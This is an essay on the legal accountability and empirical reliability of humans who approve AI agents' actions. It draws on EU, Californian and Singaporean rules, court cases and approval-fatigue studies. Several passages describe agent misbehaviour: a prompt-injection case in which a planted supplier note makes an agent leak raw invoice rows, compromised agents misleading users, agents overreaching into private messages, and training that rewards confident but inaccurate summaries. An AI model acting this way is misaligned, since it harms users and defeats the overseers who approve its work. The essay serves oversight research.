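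An agent's recommendation might likewise count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. The analogy is limited because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, while the hospital controls both its agent and its reviewer, so the hospital cannot easily separate the decision from the information behind it. A high approval rate also isn't conclusive, since reviewers would approve nearly everything if the agent were nearly always right. A regulator would need to know what Jonas looked at and whether he could have decided differently.

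National data protection authorities enforce Article 22 against the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Jonas is not a controller if he is only doing his job. The hospital could face a fine or a claim for compensation because his review was empty, and he would risk discipline at work.

California has put a similar test into detailed regulations. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about employment, housing, lending, education and healthcare. The technology falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using covered technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, which includes notifying people, letting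 them opt out in many cases and explaining how the technology works. The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules against businesses.

A business can therefore avoid these duties in California, and largely avoid Article 22 in Europe, by employing a reviewer. This gives it a reason to put somebody's name on each decision and to exaggerate how much that person does. The legal tests are sensible, but applying them requires evidence about individual reviews, which job titles and click logs cannot provide.

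### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework is written specifically for AI agents. It is voluntary, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring it, but a court might one day treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the January version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It states that the organisations deploying agents and the humans overseeing them "remain accountable" for what the agents do. It does not specify to whom an overseer is accountable or what consequences they could face, so it describes only part of a relation of accountability as Bovens defines it. The framework suggests responsibilities for leaders, product teams, cybersecurity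 teams and users, but does not list approvers separately. An employee like Mara would presumably be a user, whose listed duties are to use agents responsibly, attend training, follow policies and report problems.

A case study in the May version, also titled *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes the manager's responsibility from the reviewer's more clearly. The professional services firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Subject specialists check and approve each draft, while a "use case owner" remains accountable for using the application responsibly and ensuring suitable oversight. At the hospital, this would make the manager accountable for whether Mara's job was possible and Mara accountable for how she did it.

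Both versions advise keeping approval requests short at the checkpoints where a person must decide. The May version also recommends making the risk clear in each request and blocking an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. It cites the coding agent of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, in which permission to edit files expires when the session ends but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The software can request approval again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already allowed.

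The May version proposes auditing human oversight by measuring how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. The May version also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

These figures are useful for deciding whom to ask, but they are weak evidence of misconduct. A careful reviewer will have a low override rate if the agent makes few mistakes. A reviewer who knows that the hospital tracks her rate could reject a few harmless payments each week to look independent. If everybody else approves payments without reading them, the reviewer whose rate stands out may be the only one reading. A hospital could learn more by adding known forgeries to the queue and counting how many each reviewer stops.

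### Negligence and the employer

Negligence law can reach Mara personally. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care and thereby caused harm of a kind that the law compensates. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses a test familiar in American courts, the Learned Hand formula, to explain what care is reasonable. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution for which

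B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. On the invented figures used earlier, B is 500 euros for a call to the supplier and P × L is 1,800 euros, so Mara should have called.

The same test applies to how the hospital organised her work. Suppose it sends her 400 payments a day, she can properly check about 100, and three or four extra reviewers would cost 1,000 euros a day. If one payment in 20,000 is a fraud of 180,000 euros that a proper check would catch, the expected loss from the 300 unchecked payments is 2,700 euros a day. That is more than the reviewers would cost, so the hospital should have hired them.

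Htin doubts that the formula currently works for AI oversight. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot verify its findings by looking. The burden of checking (B) then approaches infinity, and the formula can excuse everyone. In other cases, a court that cannot reconstruct what went wrong may, in hindsight, infer carelessness from the accident itself. Htin adds that a regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot reliably perform is setting them up to break the law.

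To fix this, Htin proposes defining B through duties that a court can check. Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around what people can actually do, and train staff for the system's failures as well as its normal operation. Developers would have to show that they followed a recognised technical standard, or face a presumption of negligence if their system caused unexplained harm. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

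The proposal would shift attention from the reviewer's final click to earlier, better-informed choices. But the difficulty Htin describes is greatest when the reviewer has no way to check the output, and in many approvals the reviewer does have one. Mara, for example, could telephone a supplier without understanding neural networks. Even in the diagnostic case, a hospital could require a second test or decide not to use the system. The formula also wouldn't make a breach "mathematically evident", as Htin hopes, because P is usually a guess.

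An employer is normally liable if an employee's negligent approval, given in the course of her work, injures somebody outside the organisation, even if the employer was not itself at fault. This vicarious liability does not fit the agent, which is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a claimant would usually argue that the organisation itself was careless. The organisation cannot pass the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

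In Mara's case, the main victim is her employer, the hospital. It ordinarily still owes the supplier, so it pays twice unless it can recover the first payment. Whether it can make Mara pay depends on the country. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), Britain's highest court held that a lorry driver had to reimburse his employer for an accident he had negligently caused. German labour courts protect employees more. They generally excuse slight negligence, divide the loss for ordinary negligence and impose full liability mainly for gross negligence or intent. Mara could also argue that the hospital caused part of its own loss by using one button to approve both a change of bank details and a large payment.

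Overseers can face criminal charges as well as civil claims. American prosecutors charged one with negligent homicide after a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car. An office employee like Mara is more likely to be dismissed than prosecuted or sued.

### What a lawyer's signature means

Lawyers have a much clearer personal duty, because court rules specify what their signature means. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer of record to sign each filing. By presenting it to the court, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he or she believes its legal arguments have a proper basis. A court can sanction a lawyer who makes no such inquiry, and in most cases must hold the law firm jointly responsible. A lawyer who signs a brief drafted by AI is much like someone who approves an AI agent's action, except that the rules define in advance what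 the lawyer's approval means.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also noted that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had promptly admitted the problem instead of defending the invented cases after the other side questioned them.

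Courts have also sanctioned lawyers for filings they did not draft. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's own AI tool to add case citations to a motion, and eight of the nine cases were made up. The judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion and they had not read it. The fines differed because the lawyers' faults differed, but trusting their colleague did not excuse the other two.

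A law firm's AI policy may protect the firm but not its lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and disqualified them from the case. One of them led the practice group and had not used the AI tool himself. The judge did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Other organisations might follow this example by writing a careful policy and leaving employees to bear the consequences of breaking it. Whether that is fair depends on whether the employees had time to comply.

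Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.1, supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the professional rules. Supervisors are not automatically liable for a junior's violation, but they are responsible if they ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to prevent or limit the damage and failed to act. Each state's version of the model rules binds its lawyers, and state disciplinary authorities enforce it. In *Ayinde* (2025), another case about false citations, the High Court in London similarly called on managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

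A junior lawyer can gain some protection by raising a doubt with her superior. Under Model Rule 5.2, acting on a superior's orders does not excuse a lawyer who breaks the rules, but a junior is protected if she follows the superior's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Mara is not a lawyer, and few office workers have such a rule. If a similar rule covered her, the reply "I have just spoken to the supplier on the number we have on file" might protect her, while "do it anyway" would not. The rule does not require the junior to put her question in writing, but without a note she may find it hard to prove that she asked it.

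### Does any of these rules require a record of objections?

None of the AI rules described here requires an overseer to record an objection before an action runs, and the records they do require are mostly about the system.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What record it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 19 | The provider | National authorities or the AI Office | Automatic logs; the verifiers' identities for remote biometric identification |
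| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | National authorities in most cases | The automatic logs, for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation controlling the data | Data protection authorities and courts | None of the reviewer's doubts |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | The privacy agency and the attorney general | None of the reviewer's doubts |
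| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Nobody | None; the May version suggests written reasons for high-risk actions |
| Negligence | Overseers, employers and providers | Courts, when somebody sues | None, but existing records become evidence |
| US rules for lawyers | The signing lawyer, supervisors and usually the firm | Courts and disciplinary authorities | A signature on the filing |

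Singapore's May version comes closest. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a person to give a written justification before approving or rejecting. That would produce a dated statement before execution, which the January version did not suggest. But someone justifying an approval will naturally give reasons for it. Mara might have typed "matches order, supplier waiting" and left out her doubts, and the record would have made her look more confident than she was. To capture an objection, the organisation would have to ask for reservations on the form even from people who approve.

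Some proposals would have people record their judgement even earlier. Htin describes a sentencing system in which judges might have to enter their own reasoning before seeing the software's risk score, so that the score does not anchor them. If the judge's reasoning and the score diverged, the system would prompt the judge to reconcile them. Htin also mentions SB 833, a California bill that proposed human approval before AI executes actions in critical infrastructure. Such approval shows that somebody consented, but does not record what they thought.

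Some older institutions, including company boards and parts of the civil service, recognise recorded dissent. For overseers of AI agents, it remains a matter of employer policy or personal habit, but a written objection can still be evidence that the organisation knew of a danger, and under Article 26 it may trigger the duty to suspend a high-risk system. It can also be used against the person who wrote it. If Mara had written "this looks like fraud" and then approved the payment, the hospital's lawyers would have their best evidence that she knew the risk.

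## How often do people stop a harmful action they are asked to approve?

When researchers plant harmful actions among ordinary ones, many reviewers approve them. Reviewers stopped 14% of the harmful actions in one experiment and 76% under the best conditions in another, so the rate depends heavily on what reviewers see and how often they are asked for approval.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

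The lowest of these figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

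Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who approved prompts quickly from the start.

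The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could not have damaged anything of theirs. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since it published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default for many customers. The announcement doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. I would not rely on 13.6% as an estimate for people at their ordinary jobs, but the gap is large, and academic researchers with no such product to defend have also found that people miss a lot. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed that the agent was misleading them.

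Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence that users approve carelessly. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. These plans describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users usually have an opinion about that. They may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. But it does suggest that people who approve nearly every command still use some judgment.

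About 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work.

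### Care with code does not carry over to actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they review the agent's code and how they approve its actions. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was common even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure for them was 61%, against 67% for everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

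Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

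Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to let through four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so after an accident many would struggle to establish what they had approved.

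In *Let the Agent Do It?*, fewer than half of the practitioners who answered the permission questions (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. A fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, which is sensible if the prompt makes it obvious that a command does one of those things. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

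### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on decades of automation research to argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. The paper describes several mechanisms, three of which matter most for approvers.

Automation bias can affect the first prompt of the day. Suppose the purchasing agent at Mara's hospital labels an invoice "matched". A reviewer with automation bias treats the label as conclusive, even though the new bank account is in a country where the supplier has no office. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring, in which people who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

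Approval fatigue develops through repetition. Reviewers learn from each harmless prompt that approving is safe, and reading each one takes effort, so they pay less attention over time. In Anthropic's experiment, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so the prompts they had just answered cannot explain most of the failures. The share who stopped the command then fell from 17% to 5% later in the session, which looks like fatigue. Rest breaks might therefore restore reviewers to their early performance, but that performance may be poor.

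People lose skills over months or years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the system cannot handle. A clerk who stops matching invoices herself gradually forgets what an odd one looks like. The evidence that this happens to people who approve agents' actions is still indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other automation and of AI use in general, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

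They also describe how bad approvals could make agents harder to oversee. If developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, a tired reviewer's approval counts as much as a careful reviewer's. Training may then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which get approved whether or not they are accurate.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent needs the person to authorise actions and keep track of a plan while it runs. A third of the practitioners surveyed said that experience had made them less careful, which also counts against the objection, though some of them may have learned correctly that most prompts do not matter.

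### Displays that show the consequence

Even a careful reader can learn little from some approval prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products in use consist of a raw command on one line, the least informative of the common formats. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including security flaws that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases had both problems). Public reports overrepresent disasters, so these counts show ways that review fails but don't measure how often it does.

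A person may miss the harm even when the request describes the next step exactly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file would break the user's instruction only because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

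Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Display | What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
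| Exact action | The description and the precise details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's original instruction and every earlier event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, organised around the effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence display quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. Text directly above the buttons says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The display does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction. The reviewer can inspect the events behind the statement.

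Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were organised by consequence. The second drop is uncertain: after adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each display, and one person's decisions tend to be similar. People gave 39 unsafe approvals with the log and 29 with the facts organised by consequence. Each person saw six harmful requests, so two unusually careless volunteers in the log group could have produced that difference.

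The study also gave participants unusually good reason to be suspicious, because half of the requests were harmful. A reviewer who meets one fraud in 20,000 payments has much less reason to read closely. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the consequence display did no better than the log, and participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues add that reviewers may trust the summary too much. If the software that traces the file's history makes a mistake, a confidently worded statement above the buttons could create the automation bias it was meant to prevent.

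*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

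*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar misplaced confidence among 36 people who worked with a coding agent. They readily noticed when the agent's program visibly failed, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while feeling sure of the result. Some had run checks too general to expose the problem, and others had found evidence of it but misread it. A payment to a fraudster's account also causes no visible failure, because the bank transfer goes through as normal.

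### Asking less often

People who tire of prompts could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model approved 8 of the necessary actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, to the person. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

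The people who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action and 54% in the group with the model. The adjusted gap between the rule-writers and the group asked to approve every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model group was less certain. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they usually agreed when the assistant asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rule-writers still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

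It is unclear why the rule-writers agreed so often. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected. Yan's definition of overreach also includes actions that a user might welcome. All 31 rule-writers who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, which does not suggest a failure of oversight. But 17 of the 23 who saw a request to read private messages approved that too. The simulation touched no real accounts, so participants risked nothing by approving a request.

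The group asked to approve every action stopped harmful ones far more often than Anthropic's testers did. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differed. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers saw one harmful action, written as a command, in a session that could run past 50 prompts.

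Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to work out how many actions a system should refer to a reviewer who tires. After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards. A system that refers too little lets dangerous actions through by itself. One that refers too much sends them to somebody who has stopped reading.

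Beyond a certain point, referring more actions made the simulated system less safe. On a set of 125 actions with C at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when everything was referred, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were referred. With C at 50, the best referral rate was 72%, which reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through from 39% to 22%.

Turan presents this as a consequence of the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to data from real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is optimistic because Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. It is still useful for a hospital deciding whether to add prompts, because it includes the way each prompt reduces the attention left for the next. But if reviewers catch little even when fresh, sending them fewer prompts will not help much, and the hospital needs some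 other check.

Software can remove many approval prompts without requiring anyone to predict what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, reduced its prompts by 84%. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the file system held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. The software cannot undo a password leak or a payment, so actions that could cause either still need a check beforehand.

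*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight methods for agents that operate computers. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them. This fits the other results. Designers seem to have more success keeping bad actions away from reviewers than making reviewers better at catching them.

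### What a click proves

A logged approval is good evidence that somebody using the reviewer's account let the action run, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the request, understood it or agreed with it.

In a study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 110 of 120 legitimate requests and 66 of 120 harmful ones with the plain prompt, compared with 103 and 29 with the consequence display. Approval was about 1.7 times as likely for a legitimate request as for a harmful one with the plain prompt, and about 3.6 times as likely with the consequence display. Reviewers answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly after the plain prompt and 81.7% after the consequence display. An investigator should therefore hesitate to infer from an approval under a plain prompt that the reviewer knew what the action would do.

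The investigator also cannot infer that Mara did not know about the danger. The figures describe groups, and she had noticed the danger that most of Anthropic's testers let pass. If she later claimed that approval fatigue had stopped her from seeing it, her claim would be false, even though the research would make it plausible.

An investigator needs to know what was on the screen to learn more from a click, so the system should keep a copy of the prompt and run exactly the action the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if any detail changes after approval. If Mara's prompt displayed the old and new bank accounts side by side, her approval is evidence that she had the relevant fact in front of her.

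Volunteers who saw the consequence display took about half a minute to decide, so an approval after two seconds suggests that the reviewer did not read it. Spending a minute does not show that the reviewer was careful, because they may have been doing something else. Opening the supporting evidence is a better sign of careful review, although Dissanayake and colleagues warn that such activity may involve no real evaluation.

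Mitchell and colleagues suggest several practices that would make approvals more informative. One is to plant known errors, like the forgeries the hospital could add to Mara's queue. If Mara had stopped 19 of the last 20 planted forgeries, her approval of a real one would be surprising, and an investigator would ask what was different that day. If she had stopped only 2, the hospital would already have known that her approval offered little protection. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is also a form of surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use the scores against staff.

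Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers record their own judgement first, as in Htin's sentencing example, which leaves evidence of independent thought. They also propose that nobody who benefits from an approval should be the reviewer, which would end Mara's role conflict.

Approvers are also easier to blame when they have better evidence. A rested reviewer who saw the consequence stated plainly, had time to check and faced no pressure has few excuses for approving a harmful action. But when the prompt was a bare line of code and the 300th of the day, whoever designed the job can no longer easily claim ignorance, because published experiments show that reviewers catch few harmful actions from such prompts.

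## Who gets blamed when an approved action causes harm?

After an accident with an automated system, people often blame whoever was closest to it, even if that person had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named such people after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure. An approver is an obvious candidate for this blame, because the log shows who approved the action and when.

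### The accidents behind the idea

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water to the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

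Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made things worse, but managers had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's organisation, yet wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The cockpit design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. At extreme angles the computer rejected the sensor readings and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that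 these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Despite these problems with the aircraft, American news reports focused on the pilots.

The designers had automated the routine work and left people the emergencies, as in Bainbridge's "irony of automation". The rules about responsibility did not change to match. American regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. A company policy that "the approver is responsible for the action" would similarly put the blame on someone who sees only one step of an agent's work.

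Elish does not think that operators always become crumple zones. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. On this account, operators are more likely to become crumple zones when they could see that something was wrong and the news breaks before anyone has investigated.

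Two accidents chosen because they fit the idea cannot show how common the pattern is. The idea is also hard to refute from accident reports alone, because operators usually did contribute to the accident and nobody can measure exactly how much blame they deserved. Evidence against it would be cases where the public blamed designers from the start, or where operators received no more blame than their actual control justified.

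### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

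According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, about six seconds before the crash. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to brake in that case. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

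The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely used its cameras to check whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected some operator to look away eventually. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

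The criminal case concerned only Vasquez, the safety driver. An Arizona county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was facing a charge of negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The local television station ABC15 reported that, under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, which Htin contrasts with the charge against Vasquez.

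The Tempe crash therefore only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road, and she could probably have saved Herzberg by watching it. But an organisation made her lapse more likely and its consequences worse, and no court convicted anyone there. The NTSB, which had no power to punish anyone, could give the fuller account because it does not assign fault and because American law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

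### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

Unlike accident reports, experiments can compare the same accident with and without a human monitor. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans to rate blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100 for crashes that killed a pedestrian. In one study, with 779 participants, whoever was driving failed to swerve, as did any second driver. The table gives the average ratings, with blame and causal responsibility combined.

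| Who controlled the car | Rating of the person | Rating of the car or its maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person drives alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person drives, machine monitors | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, person monitors | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine drives alone, person is a passenger | 32.6 | 75.6 |

When the passenger was made a monitor, their blame rating more than doubled and the machine's fell by 16 points. The monitor was blamed almost as much as someone driving alone.

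This supports Elish, except that people were not blamed more for monitoring a machine than for monitoring a human driver. In another of the studies, the two kinds of monitor received about the same blame rating (73 and 74), while the machine received less blame than a human driver would have for the same mistake (57 against 74). Participants did not generally excuse machines, though. They blamed a machine that wrongly overrode a person who was driving correctly about as much as they blamed a person who wrongly overrode a machine. Awad and colleagues worry that juries who blame machines less than people for the same mistake will put too little pressure on manufacturers.

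Newer experiments on AI agents fit the crumple zone less well. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had also told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's rating rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. Participants put more blame on whoever had chosen the harmful means, even when that was the person further from the harm. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

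An approver falls between these two users, because the agent chooses the means and she allows them. Carro and Lagnado did not test this case, but their results suggest that how plainly the approval prompt described the action would matter. Someone who approved "send 180,000 euros to a new account" looks more like the user who specified the means than someone who approved only the name of a script does.

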